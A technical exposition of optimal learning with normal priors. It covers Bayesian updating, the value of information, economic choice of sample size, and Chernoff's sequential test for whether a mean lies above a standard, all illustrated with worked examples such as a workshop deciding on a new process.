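# When to pay for another noisy observation: optimal learning with normal beliefs and the one-armed bandit

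## Normal beliefs, precision and what one observation is worth

Optimal learning is the part of statistics and decision theory that deals with buying information. Someone must choose between options without knowing how good one of them is, and can learn more at a cost. A clinic comparing a new drug with an old one faces this problem, as does an oil company deciding whether to drill. Much of the mathematics dates from the 1950s and 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) complained that statisticians treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe". They proposed instead to measure a sample's value in the same units as the decision's payoffs and compare it with the sample's cost.

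The simplest version of the problem has two options. One has an unknown average payoff θ, and the other, the standard, has a known average payoff m. The decision-maker can observe the unknown option, and each observation x equals θ plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The decision-maker knows σ², an assumption that a later section on clinical trials drops.

Earlier experiments, the research literature, expert judgement and computer models all give some idea of where θ lies before we observe it. A normal distribution, called the prior, can represent that idea, with the mean μ0 as the best guess and the variance σ0² as the uncertainty about it. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, warn against confusing the prior, which describes a person's beliefs, with the noise, which is also normal but is a fact about the world. They use normal beliefs for most of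 their book because the central limit theorem makes the normal distribution a good approximation in many settings, even for success rates once the trials are fairly numerous. It fits badly when the unknown quantity cannot be negative, such as the rate at which a garage serves its customers, or when the data consist of a handful of successes and failures.

The running example in this report is a workshop that may switch to a new process. Its engineers score the present process at 0. Their belief about the new one's gain, in thousands of dollars over its life, is normal with mean 1 and variance 4, or a standard deviation of 2. This gives the new process a 31% chance of being worse than the present one. A trial run shows the true gain plus noise with variance 4.

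### What an observation does to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the belief after the data, the posterior. For each possible value of θ, multiply the prior density by the density of the observation x if that value were the true one, then rescale so that the total comes to one. Multiplying two normal curves means adding their exponents. Apart from a factor of −½, the sum is

(θ − μ0)²/σ0² + (x − θ)²/σ²

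Both terms are quadratic in θ, so the sum is quadratic too. Completing the square leaves a single term in (θ − μ1)² and a remainder without θ, which the rescaling absorbs. The posterior is therefore another normal curve, with

1/σ1² = 1/σ0² + 1/σ²

μ1 = (μ0/σ0² + x/σ²) / (1/σ0² + 1/σ²)

Precision is one divided by the variance. In the first line, the precisions of the prior and the observation add. In the second, the new mean is the average of the old mean and the observation, each weighted by its precision.

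It is often easier to count the prior in observations. Let n0 = σ²/σ0². This effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry as much precision as the prior does, and it need not be a whole number. After n real observations with average x̄,

σn² = σ²/(n0 + n)

μn = (n0μ0 + n·x̄)/(n0 + n)

so the prior behaves like n0 earlier observations that happened to average μ0. For the workshop n0 is 4/4 = 1. Suppose that the first trial run shows a gain of 5. The new best estimate is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and the new variance is 4/2 = 2. If a second run shows 0, the estimate drops to (1 + 5 + 0)/3 = 2 and the variance to 4/3. The order of the runs makes no difference, and neither does updating after each run or once at the end.

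The formula for the posterior variance does not contain x, so the engineers know before the first trial run that their variance afterwards will be 2, whether the run shows 5, −3 or 500. This makes planning much simpler, but it is also a weakness. A reading of 500 should make the engineers doubt the assumed noise, yet under the model it only moves the estimate to 250.5 and leaves the variance at 2. For beliefs of other shapes, the variance is only guaranteed to shrink on average.

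The posterior mean is the part that nobody can know in advance, and nobody can even predict which way it will move. Averaged over all the results that the engineers think possible, the estimate after the run equals the estimate before it. Powell and Ryzhov explain that if the engineers expected the data to raise their estimate by some amount on average, they should raise it by that amount now, because the old figure was not their best guess.

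### How far the estimate will move

Although the direction is unpredictable, the likely size of the movement is not, and the value of the data depends on it. Split the present error in the estimate into two pieces:

θ − μ0 = (θ − μn) + (μn − μ0)

The second piece is the distance that the estimate moves when the data arrive, and the first is the error that remains. Given the data, the remaining error averages zero, so the two pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add. The total is the prior variance, σ²/n0. The variance of the remaining error is the posterior variance, σ²/(n0 + n). Subtraction gives the variance of the movement:

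σ̃² = σ²/n0 − σ²/(n0 + n) = nσ²/[n0(n0 + n)]

So the variance that n observations remove from the belief equals the variance of the new estimate, as predicted before the observations are made. The square root of this variance, σ̃, is the predictive standard deviation. For one trial run, σ̃² is 4/(1 × 2) = 2. Calculating it directly gives the same result. Before the run, the reading x has variance 4 + 4 = 8, because both θ and the noise are uncertain, so the new estimate (1 + x)/2 has variance 8/4 = 2.

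σ̃ rises as the sample grows, though newcomers often expect it to fall because a bigger sample gives a more accurate average. The estimate stays at μ0 if there is no data, but it approaches θ as the sample grows without limit, so before sampling, its limit is as uncertain as θ itself. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the distribution of the future estimate "preposterous" and described it as spreading out from a single point towards the prior as the sample grows.

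### The value of information

A decision-maker who must choose now takes the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the larger of μ0 and m. After n observations, the higher expected payoff is the larger of μn and m. The value of information is the expected difference between these two payoffs, before subtracting any cost.

Suppose that μ0 is above m, as in the workshop. The data change the choice only if the estimate falls below m, and the switch then saves m − μn. Write the future estimate as μ0 + σ̃Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and let z = (μ0 − m)/σ̃. The switch happens when Z is less than −z, and it saves σ̃(−z − Z). Now average this saving over all outcomes, counting zero wherever there is no switch. The −z part contributes −zΦ(−z), where Φ(−z) is the probability that Z falls below −z. The −Z part contributes φ(z), the height of the standard normal curve at z, because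 that is what −uφ(u) integrates to from minus infinity up to −z. The case of μ0 below m is the mirror image, so in general

value of information = σ̃Ψ(|μ0 − m|/σ̃), with Ψ(z) = φ(z) − zΦ(−z)

The argument of Ψ is the gap between the best guess and the standard, divided by σ̃, which measures how far the data could move the best guess. The loss function Ψ converts this ratio into an average saving, and multiplying by σ̃ puts the saving back into units of payoff. Ψ falls quickly as the gap grows, from 0.399 at no gap to 0.083 at one σ̃ and 0.0085 at two.

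For one trial run in the workshop, σ̃ is 1.414, z is 0.707 and Ψ is 0.141, which makes the run worth 0.20, or about 200 dollars. The run reverses the decision if its result is below −1, which has a probability of 24%, and the estimate is then 0.83 below zero on average. Multiplying these two numbers gives the same value, 0.24 × 0.83 = 0.20.

| Trial runs | Variance afterwards | σ̃ | Value of information |
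|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.91 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The bottom row is the value of perfect information. As n grows, σ̃ approaches the prior standard deviation σ0, and the formula becomes σ0Ψ(|μ0 − m|/σ0). No sample, however large, can be worth more than this, so a study of the new process is not worth buying if it costs more than 400 dollars. This value, 0.40, is also the expected opportunity cost of deciding today, which is the payoff the engineers should expect to lose because they might pick the wrong process. One run removes half of this expected loss. Returns diminish from the first run here, but when the best guess is far from the standard, a first observation can be nearly worthless and a larger batch can be well worth running, which complicates the choice of batch size.

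Information has value only if it might change the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer show this by valuing a result after it is known. The reading of 5 moved the workshop's estimate from 1 to 3, but the engineers would have adopted the new process anyway, so in hindsight the run was worth nothing. A reading of −3 would have moved the estimate to −1 and saved them 1 by stopping them from adopting the process. The 0.20 is the average of these values over all possible readings, weighted by their probabilities. If the engineers' first guess had been 4 instead of 1, with the same variance, a trial run would have taught them as much about θ but been worth only 0.001.

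Intuition is a poor guide to these quantities. In an example from Bickel (2008), *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, an oil company believes that a well is worth 10 million dollars, with a standard deviation of 20 million. Not drilling pays nothing. The ratio of gap to standard deviation is 0.5, as in the workshop, and perfect information is worth 3.96 million. A seismic survey whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value costs 2 million. There are two intuitive arguments for buying it. The first is that perfect information is worth far more than 2 million. The second is that a survey half as good as perfect information must be worth half as much, or about 2 million. Bickel reports that practitioners and students find the second argument compelling.

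Both arguments fail. Imperfect information is worth as much as perfect information would be if the standard deviation were reduced from σ0 to σ̃, the correlation times σ0. Here σ̃ is 10 million and the gap is one σ̃, so the survey is worth about 0.83 million to a risk-neutral company. A survey with a correlation 25% higher would be worth about 1.5 million, or 80% more. The rule of thumb that a correlation of 0.5 gives half the value of perfect information holds exactly only when the best guess equals the standard, which is also where information is worth most.

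The formula assumes risk neutrality and a correct prior variance, and both assumptions are questionable. When Bickel makes the oil company moderately risk-averse, the value of perfect information about the well rises from 3.96 to 4.90 million. The prior variance matters more. Suppose the workshop's engineers are overconfident and set their prior standard deviation σ0 at 1 when it should be 2. Their prior then carries as much weight as four observations, and one trial run appears to be worth 0.002, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Overconfident people will therefore see little reason to collect the data that could correct them, and nothing in the calculation will alert them to the mistake. So σ0 needs at least as much care as the prior mean μ0.

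### Four kinds of price

*Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) measures both the cost of sampling and the expected opportunity cost of a wrong choice in money, and minimises their sum. It contrasts this with the more usual practice of fixing an error rate or a sample size in advance, which gives no reason to use the same error rate whether an observation costs a hundredth of a cent or 100,000 dollars. If the workshop can buy only one trial run, it should do so only if the price c is below 0.20. If it can buy another run after seeing the first, the limit rises slightly, to about 0.21, because the first reading may leave the estimate close to zero, where a second is worth more. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest that patients cured or hours of research could replace money as the common unit, provided that the decision-maker values each extra unit equally.

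In other cases, making an observation means giving up expected reward. One of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples is a clinic with an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one with an estimated cure rate of 45%, a belief equivalent to 51 observations. Trying the new drug on 50 more patients costs no extra money, but the director should expect about 2.5 fewer cures among them. The trial might also show that the new drug is better after all, which would benefit the N patients who come later. The expected benefit is about 0.004N cures. The book gives 0.0206N because two multipliers in the last line of the calculation are swapped, but even perfect information would be worth only about 0.01N. The trial is therefore worthwhile if it will guide the treatment of roughly 600 patients or more, not the hundred or so implied by the printed figure. When the unknown option already looks better than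 the standard, trying it gives up no expected reward, because the decision-maker would choose it anyway. This tradeoff between reward and learning arises in the one-armed bandit, in which someone repeatedly chooses between an unknown option and a known standard and learns only from the unknown one.

Delay also reduces the value of an observation. Suppose a trial run is free but holds up the workshop's decision by a year, and a payoff a year from now is worth only d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor. Deciding now gives an expected payoff of 1. Deciding after the run gives 1.20, a year late. Waiting is worthwhile only if 1.20d exceeds 1, so d must be above 0.83. Delay loses more value when the option looks better, because a larger payoff is postponed, so it can be better to skip the test on a very promising project.

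Finally, each observation may use up one unit of a fixed budget. Powell and Ryzhov mention a scientist who can test 20 or 30 compounds over a summer before the money runs out. With one unknown option and a known standard, the decision-maker uses the whole budget, because an observation with no further cost never has negative value. With several unknown options, testing one compound uses up a test of another, so the scientist has to decide where the next observation would be worth most. The calculation for each compound is the one that gave 0.20 for the workshop, with the best of the other compounds in place of the standard.

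## Choosing the size of a single sample before accepting or rejecting

The simplest way to buy information is to choose a number of observations n, pay for them all together, and use their average to decide whether to accept the unknown option or keep the standard. Many trials have to work this way. For example, a farmer who compares a new wheat with the old one sows every plot in the same week and learns nothing until the harvest. Raiffa and Schlaifer worked through the problem in 1961, and Chick and colleagues take their main example from the version in DeGroot's textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970).

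The best n minimises the cost of sampling plus the opportunity cost that is still expected after the sample:

total cost = cn + σ0Ψ(|μ0 − m|/σ0) − σ̃Ψ(|μ0 − m|/σ̃)

The middle term is the expected loss from deciding today, which does not depend on n. The last term is the value of n observations. (Chick and colleagues print √σ0 instead of σ0 in the middle term, but their numbers fit the formula given here.) If a trial run costs the workshop 20 dollars, three runs are best, because together they are worth 303 dollars and cost 60, and a fourth would add only 19 dollars of value.

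The same method works for beliefs and data with other distributions. *Optimal sample size for the Birnbaum-Saunders distribution under a decision-theoretic approach* (2020) applies it to a distribution that engineers use to model the time until a material fails from fatigue. The paper estimates the expected loss by simulation, then adds the sampling cost cn.

### A square-root rule

When the best guess equals the standard, Ψ(0) is just φ(0), or 0.399, and the opportunity cost left after n observations is

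φ(0) · (σ/√n0) · [1 − √(n/(n0 + n))]

If n is much larger than n0, the square root is close to 1 − n0/[2(n0 + n)], which leaves approximately

φ(0)σ√n0 / [2(n0 + n)]

The expected loss from a wrong decision falls in proportion to 1/(n0 + n), faster than the standard error of an average, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. A larger sample narrows the range of θ in which a mistake is likely and also reduces the typical loss from a mistake in that range.

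One more observation reduces the remaining cost by about φ(0)σ√n0/[2(n0 + n)²] and costs c. Setting the two equal gives

n0 + n = √(φ(0)σ√n0 / (2c))

Chick and colleagues set σ = 100,000, n0 = 5 and c = 1, with the prior mean and the standard both at 0. The prior standard deviation is then about 44,700, and deciding without data has an expected opportunity cost of about 17,800. The rule gives 206 observations. The exact optimum is 207, where the total cost is 418.6, with 207 from sampling and 212 from remaining opportunity cost. The split is nearly even because sampling costs cn and the remaining opportunity cost at the optimum is about c(n0 + n). If an observation costs 1/8 instead of 1, the best sample size rises to 594 and the total cost falls to 148.9. An eightfold fall in price multiplies n0 + n by roughly √8, or 2.8.

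The exact size matters little. The total cost would be 530 with 100 observations and 510 with 400, so halving or doubling the sample of 207 adds about a quarter to the cost.

Since √n0 equals σ/σ0, a wider prior makes the best sample smaller. If the prior standard deviation were four times as large, the best sample would be about 105 observations. Under a wide prior, θ probably lies far from the standard, so fewer observations are enough to show which side it is on.

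### The price sets the error rate

Conventional planning of sample sizes uses neither the price nor the prior. The planner names the smallest gap worth detecting and a tolerable error rate, and these two numbers fix n. For a gap of 2,000 and an error rate of 5%, the example would need (1.645 × 100,000/2,000)², or 6,764 observations. With only 207, the chance of choosing wrongly when the true gap is 2,000 is Φ(−2,000√207/100,000), which is 39%. (Chick and colleagues also print a slightly lower figure, 0.385, for a choice based on the posterior mean. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean and the sample average always have the same sign, so the chance is 0.387 for both.)

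A statistician would call this test badly underpowered, but the decision-maker accepts the risk deliberately because a wrong choice at that gap loses only 2,000, and the prior probability that θ lies within 2,000 of zero is just 3.6%. Taking 6,764 observations instead of 207 would cost 6,557 more and save about 205 in expected opportunity cost. Chick and colleagues calculate that the economically optimal sample would meet the 5% guarantee only if an observation cost less than about 1/1,030. For gaps above about 11,400, which have an 80% probability under the prior, 207 observations already keep the chance of error below 5%.

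Averaged over the whole prior, the chance of choosing the wrong option after 207 observations is 4.9%. This is close to the conventional 5% only by coincidence, because the error chance depends on the price of an observation. It is 2.9% when each observation costs 1/8, and 16% when each costs 100 and the best sample size is 17.

Significance testing also sets a bar for accepting the new option, usually a t-statistic (the observed gap divided by its standard error) of at least 1.645. In the economic version the decision-maker accepts whenever the posterior mean is above m. In terms of the sample average, the condition is

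x̄ > m + n0(m − μ0)/n

If the prior mean equals the standard, any sample average above the standard is enough to accept. If the prior mean is lower, the sample average must exceed the standard by enough to offset the difference, and the required excess shrinks as n grows.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, compare the two approaches for a firm with 1,000 business units and an idea that might raise revenue. Most of the firm's ideas fail, so its belief about the percentage gain has mean −5 and standard deviation 5. The noise per unit has standard deviation 30, and an experiment on all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue. The best plan tests 110 units and adopts the idea if the t-statistic is above 0.57, for an expected profit of 0.16% of revenue. A standard power calculation, with an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5%, gives a sample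 of 890 units. If the firm tests that many and adopts the idea only when the t-statistic is above 1.645, it loses 0.54% of revenue on average, mostly because of the cost of the test. When testing is ten times cheaper, the best plan tests 430 units and earns 0.33%, while the conventional plan earns 0.27%. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues point out that the conventional test is too large here because of these particular numbers. With others, the power calculation could give too small a sample, because it uses neither the cost of testing nor the prior mean.

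### Estimating a number is a different problem

Suppose the workshop's engineers do not have to choose between processes but must state the gain itself, perhaps in a quotation to a customer, and an error of e costs them e². Their best statement is the posterior mean, and their expected loss is the posterior variance. The total cost is

cn + σ²/(n0 + n)

which is lowest at n0 + n = σ/√c. If a run costs 0.04, or 40 dollars, that is 2/0.2 = 10, so they should make nine runs.

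The best sample size is nine runs, whatever the readings are. The readings do not affect the posterior variance, so an early reading cannot make a later one more or less useful. Engineers who watch the data arrive have no reason to stop sooner or continue longer than planned.

For an accept-or-reject decision, the value of another observation depends on both the variance and the estimate's distance from the standard. Suppose the workshop's first run shows −1, which moves the estimate from 1 to 0. A second run is then worth 326 dollars. If the first run instead shows 5, the estimate rises to 3 and a second run is worth about two cents, although the variance is 2 in both cases. A buyer committed to a fixed batch pays for the later observations even when the early ones have settled the matter, so someone free to stop at any moment can improve on the 207.

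Squared error also guarantees diminishing returns, because the value of n observations is the variance they remove, σ̃², and each observation removes less than the one before. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, look for conditions that guarantee diminishing returns. They remark that plausible general statements about the value of information are false, so any positive result needs restrictions on the decision problem.

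### When the first observations are worth nothing

Additional observations are not guaranteed to have diminishing returns when the choice is between an option and a standard. Suppose the option has a prior mean of −1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the standard is 0, so n0 is 100. Each observation costs 0.0001.

| Observations | σ̃ | Value | Cost |
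|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.0251 | 0.0100 |
| 242 | 0.84 | 0.0483 | 0.0242 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.0833 | – |

A single reading would have to exceed 100 to lift the estimate above zero. The decision-maker expects a reading of −1 with a standard deviation of about 10, so a reading that high is ten standard deviations away and practically impossible. After 100 readings, the average needs to exceed only 1, which has a probability of 8%. Any batch of fewer than 29 readings, including a single one, costs more than it is worth. A batch of 100 is worth two and a half times its cost, and the best batch size is 242.

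The curve of value against n therefore has the shape of an S, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again as it nears the value of perfect information. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues derive the point at which it stops bending upwards. With k for the gap between prior mean and standard, measured in prior standard deviations, it is

n̂ = (n0/8) · [k² − 1 + √(k⁴ + 14k² + 1)]

In the example k is 1 and n̂ is n0/2, or 50 observations. When k is 0, n̂ is 0 and returns diminish from the start, as in the example with 207 observations. For the workshop, n̂ is 0.17, so the flat part ends within the first run. Powell and Ryzhov plot a case with a gap of 5 and a prior standard deviation of 1.5. Their curve seems to have diminishing returns throughout when the noise standard deviation is 1, and is plainly an S when it is 2.5. By the formula, the bend is at 1.5 observations in the first case and about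 9 in the second. They add that the problem is common when an observation is only a success or a failure, as when a coach judges a new player by whether the team wins.

Because the value curve is S-shaped, the rule of buying until the next observation is worth less than its price can stop too early. In the example, it buys nothing. Solving for the size at which the next observation is worth exactly its price of 0.0001 is also unsafe, because there are two such sizes, near 16 and at 242. The smaller one gives the lowest value net of cost on the early part of the curve. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues prove that the larger one is always optimal if any batch is worth more than it costs.

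The best sample size can also jump as the price per observation changes. In the example, the average value per observation is highest, at about 0.00025, in a batch of a little over 100. The best sample is none at any price above that and more than 100 at a price just below it, and no price makes 20 or 50 observations the best choice. Halving a study's budget may therefore leave a study that was not worth starting.

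Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the general observation to Radner and Stiglitz (1984), who showed that the value of information need not have diminishing returns. A very small amount of information barely moves beliefs, so the old choice remains the best or nearly the best, and the gain is negligible even relative to the amount of information. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible signals. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, noted that this rules out most analyses of how much information to buy, including those with normal observations, and gave conditions under which the result holds in a more general setting. Whitmeyer adds that whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the amount of information,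 since one natural measure gives diminishing returns everywhere and another almost never does. In a sampling problem the decision-maker pays per observation, so the relevant measure is the number of observations.

Frazier and Powell (2010) find in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that, when many options look identical beforehand and the number of tests is fixed, it is often better to ignore some options completely than to test all of them equally. In their figure for 50 tests and up to 50 options, which Powell and Ryzhov reproduce, testing every option once is best when the noise is small. When the noise variance is 16, it is best to pick eight options arbitrarily and ignore the other 42.

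If M options share a prior with standard deviation 1 and each gets 50/M tests, their posterior means are M independent draws with standard deviation σ̃. The option with the highest posterior mean is then expected to beat the average option by σ̃ times the expected maximum of M standard normal draws. That maximum grows slowly, from 1.42 for eight options to 2.25 for fifty, while σ̃ falls as the tests are spread more thinly. With a noise variance of 16, eight options with about six tests each give a gain of 0.75, and fifty options with one test each give 0.55. Powell and Ryzhov suggest that this is one reason people shorten a long list using superficial features, such as an athlete's height or a familiar brand. The S-curve can mislead methods that choose tests one at a time by their immediate value, because the first test alone may be worth almost nothing. The usual fix is to value a run of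 tests by its average value per test.

This advice to concentrate depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, show that the best strategy changes if most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, since a small sample is enough to detect those. According to *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), when the prior is a t-distribution with heavy enough tails, it is best to split the budget equally over all the ideas. People often choose the shape of the prior for convenience, even though it can reverse the recommendation.

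### Doing without a prior

Critics of these methods ask where the prior comes from. A firm that runs many experiments can estimate it from past results. *Test & Roll*, a paper on marketing experiments, does this for website designs, display advertisements and catalogue mailings. In all three cases, the most profitable sample is substantially smaller than the one a hypothesis test would require. The workshop changes its process only once in a decade, so it has no comparable set of past results to estimate a prior from.

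A prior with an enormous standard deviation expresses near-certainty that θ is very far from the standard, so it is a poor way to represent knowing little about θ. If Chick and colleagues had made their prior standard deviation a hundred times larger, the square-root rule would have given a sample of about 21 instead of 207.

Another reply is to drop the prior and guard against the worst case. Suppose the decision-maker accepts the new option whenever the sample average is above the standard, here 0. For a fixed θ, the expected total cost is

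cn + |θ|Φ(−|θ|√n/σ)

No n is best for every θ. If θ is 0, for example, both options are equally good and every observation is wasted. So the decision-maker looks for the θ that makes a given n most expensive. A tiny gap costs little to get wrong and a huge gap is hard to get wrong, so the most expensive θ lies in between. Writing z for |θ|√n/σ turns the second term into (σ/√n) · zΦ(−z). The product zΦ(−z) is largest at z = 0.752, where it equals f* = 0.170. The worst-case total cost is then cn + f*σ/√n, and it is smallest at

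n = (σf*/2c)^(2/3)

For σ = 100,000 and c = 1, this is 416 observations, twice the earlier number. The worst gap is then about 3,700, and the chance of choosing wrongly at that gap is 23%. Chick and colleagues also let the decision-maker ignore gaps smaller than some δ. Setting δ to 2,000 changes nothing at this price because the worst gap is larger.

How much the protection costs depends on how much one trusts the prior. The table gives each plan's total cost, both averaged over the example's prior and at the worst possible θ. These two costs differ widely even for the plan that uses the prior. Chick and colleagues call 418.6 a worst-case cost, but it is the average.

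| Price c | Plan | Observations | Average total cost | Worst-case total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the prior | 207 | 419 | 1,388 |
| 1 | Worst case | 416 | 522 | 1,249 |
| 1/8 | Uses the prior | 594 | 149 | 772 |
| 1/8 | Worst case | 1,666 | 235 | 625 |

At a price of 1 per observation, the worst-case plan costs 25% more on average and reduces the worst case by 10%. At a price of 1/8, these figures are 58% and 19%. The gap in sample size widens as the price c falls, because the worst-case plan's sample grows with the two-thirds power of 1/c and the other plan's only with the square root.

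The worst-case plan still assumes that σ is known. If σ had no upper limit, neither would the term f*σ/√n or the worst-case cost. Chick and colleagues prove that, for the two-stage procedures they study, the worst-case cost remains unbounded even when σ is estimated in a first stage of sampling, so they need a cap on the variance to get a finite answer.

Ignoring a good prior costs more when the prior favors one decision. In the firm with 1,000 business units, whose ideas mostly fail, the worst-case plan earns 0.11% of revenue when a full test costs 1%, compared with 0.16% for the best plan. The power calculation loses 0.54%, and Azevedo, Mao and colleagues recommend the worst-case plan to firms without past experiments to learn from. When a full test costs 5%, the best plan is to drop the idea untested. The worst-case formula ignores the firm's poor record, so it still prescribes a test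 on 64 units, which loses 0.22% of revenue on average.

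## Stopping at any moment: is the mean above or below the standard?

A buyer who sees each observation before paying for the next can stop as soon as the answer looks clear. In 1961 Herman Chernoff studied this case, asking whether the unknown average θ is above or below the standard m. Each observation costs c, and a wrong answer costs the gap between θ and m. The payoffs are the same as for a single batch, so any gain over the best batch comes from being able to stop at any time. In the example with σ = 100,000, n0 = 5 and c = 1, this cuts the expected total cost from 419 to about 195.

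### Stop, or pay for one more

Let t stand for n0 + n, the prior's observations plus the real ones. The current estimate μ and the number t describe everything the buyer knows. Let V(μ, t) be the expected payoff from here on, after paying for any further observations, for someone who always makes the better choice. Then

V(μ, t) = the larger of max(μ, m) and −c + E[V(μ + σ̃Z, t + 1)], with σ̃ = σ/√(t(t + 1))

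The first quantity is the payoff from stopping now and taking the better option. The second is the payoff from spending c, letting the estimate move by a random amount σ̃Z, where Z is standard normal, and facing the same choice again. This is a dynamic programming equation, which defines the value of each position in terms of the values one step later. Solving it also minimises the sampling cost plus the expected opportunity cost, because V plus those two costs always equals the payoff the buyer would expect if θ were known for free.

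To work backwards through the equation, the buyer needs a final step at which stopping is certainly right, and one exists when σ is known. An observation is worth most when the estimate equals the standard, and even then it adds only φ(0)σ̃ to the expected payoff, or about 0.4σ/t. Once t exceeds 0.4σ/c, the next observation costs more than it can be worth, and so does every later one. Buying several does not help, because the expected gain from a series is the sum of the expected gains from its steps. At 20 dollars a run, the workshop should therefore never make more than about 39 trial runs. In the example with σ = 100,000, the limit is about 39,900 observations.

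Chick and colleagues credit the finite limit to Chick and Frazier's *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* (2012). They point out that the limit follows from σ and c and is not a budget set in advance. If σ is unknown, there is no limit, because a run of scattered readings can raise the estimate of the noise and therefore the number of observations that might be worth buying.

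A computer can easily work back from 40 runs, but working back from 39,900 observations, with a whole range of possible estimates at each, is more laborious. The calculation also has to be redone for each new price or noise level. Chernoff found a way to do it once for all cases.

### The estimate as a random walk

The variance of the estimate's next change equals the drop in the posterior variance, so we can measure time by how far the posterior variance has fallen from σ0² towards zero. Over any interval of this time, the change in the estimate is normal, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval, and is independent of its earlier changes. The estimate therefore follows a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with no drift.

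With real observations, the buyer sees this path only at the clock readings σ²/t. Chernoff also let the buyer stop between these readings, which slightly favours the buyer. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* describes his correction for observations that come one at a time, which brings the stopping boundaries a little closer together.

The next step removes the remaining parameters. Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation*, use three scaling constants for this, but they all follow from one unit of payoff,

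L = c^(1/3)σ^(2/3)

To tell the sign of a gap g, the buyer needs roughly σ²/g² observations, which cost cσ²/g². When g equals L, this cost and the loss from a wrong answer both equal L. Gaps much larger than L cost little to settle compared with that loss, and gaps much smaller than L are not worth settling. In the example, L is 2,154. In the workshop, where a run costs 20 dollars, L is 0.43, or 430 dollars.

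Now measure the estimate's distance from the standard in units of L, and the posterior variance in units of L²:

w = (μ − m)/L and s = (σ²/t)/L² = σ^(2/3)/(c^(2/3)t)

The cost ct of all observations so far, including the prior's at the same price, becomes 1/s in units of L. As s decreases, w moves randomly and the total cost 1/s rises. On stopping, the buyer receives the larger of w and 0. The problem no longer contains c, σ or m, which only determine where the path starts and how to convert the answer back to the original units.

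### An equation with an unknown edge

Let B(w, s) be the best expected payoff in the new units. Wherever buying is right, B equals its average value a moment later minus the cost of that moment. If s falls by a small amount h, w moves randomly with variance h, and averaging a smooth function over such a move adds h times half its second derivative. The cost 1/s rises by h/s². Collecting the terms gives

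½ ∂²B/∂w² − ∂B/∂s = 1/s²

Subtracting 1/s from B removes the right-hand side and leaves the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. Where stopping is optimal, B is the larger of w and 0.

Finding the edge between the two regions is part of the problem, which makes it a free-boundary problem. Chick and colleagues compare it to pricing an American option, which its owner may exercise at any moment. Two conditions locate the edge: B must equal the stopping payoff there, and their slopes must match. If B had a kink at the edge, a small random move across it would gain the buyer an amount of order √h for a cost of order h, so the buyer would do better to continue a little longer.

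By symmetry the upper and lower edges lie at b(s) and −b(s). In the original units, the buyer continues while

|μn − m| < c^(1/3)σ^(2/3) · b(σ^(2/3)/(c^(2/3)t))

and stops when the estimate first leaves this band. The prior does not affect the band. It only determines where on the map the buyer begins, so two people with different priors use the same boundaries, and their positions draw together as the data accumulate.

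For late stages, when s is small, b can be found by hand. The band is then so narrow that the rate at which B changes with s is small compared with 1/s², so the slope of B rises across the band at the rate 2/s². The slope must rise from 0 at the lower edge to 1 at the upper edge, over a width of 2b, so 4b/s² = 1 and b = s²/4. In the original variables, a buyer with many observations continues only while the estimate is within σ²/(4ct²) of the standard. Breakwell and Chernoff work out this end of the curve in detail in *Sequential Tests for the Mean of a Normal Distribution II (Large t)*.

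At the other end, when there are few observations and s is large, b is close to √(3s ln s). *Sequential Test for the Mean of a Normal Distribution III (Small t)* (Chernoff, 1965) treats this case. The 3 can be derived roughly as follows. To reduce the remaining risk much, the buyer must enlarge the sample by a good fraction, which costs on the order of ct, or 1/s in the new units. The expected loss from stopping when the posterior mean is z posterior standard deviations from the standard is roughly √s e^(−z²/2), ignoring slowly changing factors. The cost and the expected loss are equal when z² is 3 ln s.

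Between these ends there is no formula for the boundary. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) reports that even an integral equation for the exact boundary, which a computer can solve, was found only recently. The boundary does have an explicit solution if θ can take only two values. So do some problems in which the buyer has to estimate θ and pays for the squared error, because, as Ekström and Karatzas observe in *A Sequential Estimation Problem with Control and Discretionary Stopping* (2022), squared error ties the cost directly to the posterior variance.

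### Computing the curve

Chernoff and Petkau (1984), in *Numerical Methods For Bayes Sequential Decision Problems*, computed b with a method that is simple to program. They replace the Brownian motion with a walk on a grid. Each time s falls by h, w goes up or down by √h, each with probability one half. The calculation uses backward induction. It starts at very small s, where stopping is right everywhere because another step costs more than it could bring, and moves to larger s one column at a time. At each point, the computer compares the cost of stopping with the average of the two values already found one step later, keeps the smaller, and marks the point "stop" or "continue". The marks show roughly where the edge runs.

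The edge found this way is too close to the centre, because a walk on a grid has fewer chances to stop. Moving it outwards by about half a grid step, 0.5√h, corrects most of the error. A better correction uses the computed values at the last two "continue" points to estimate where the edge lies between grid lines.

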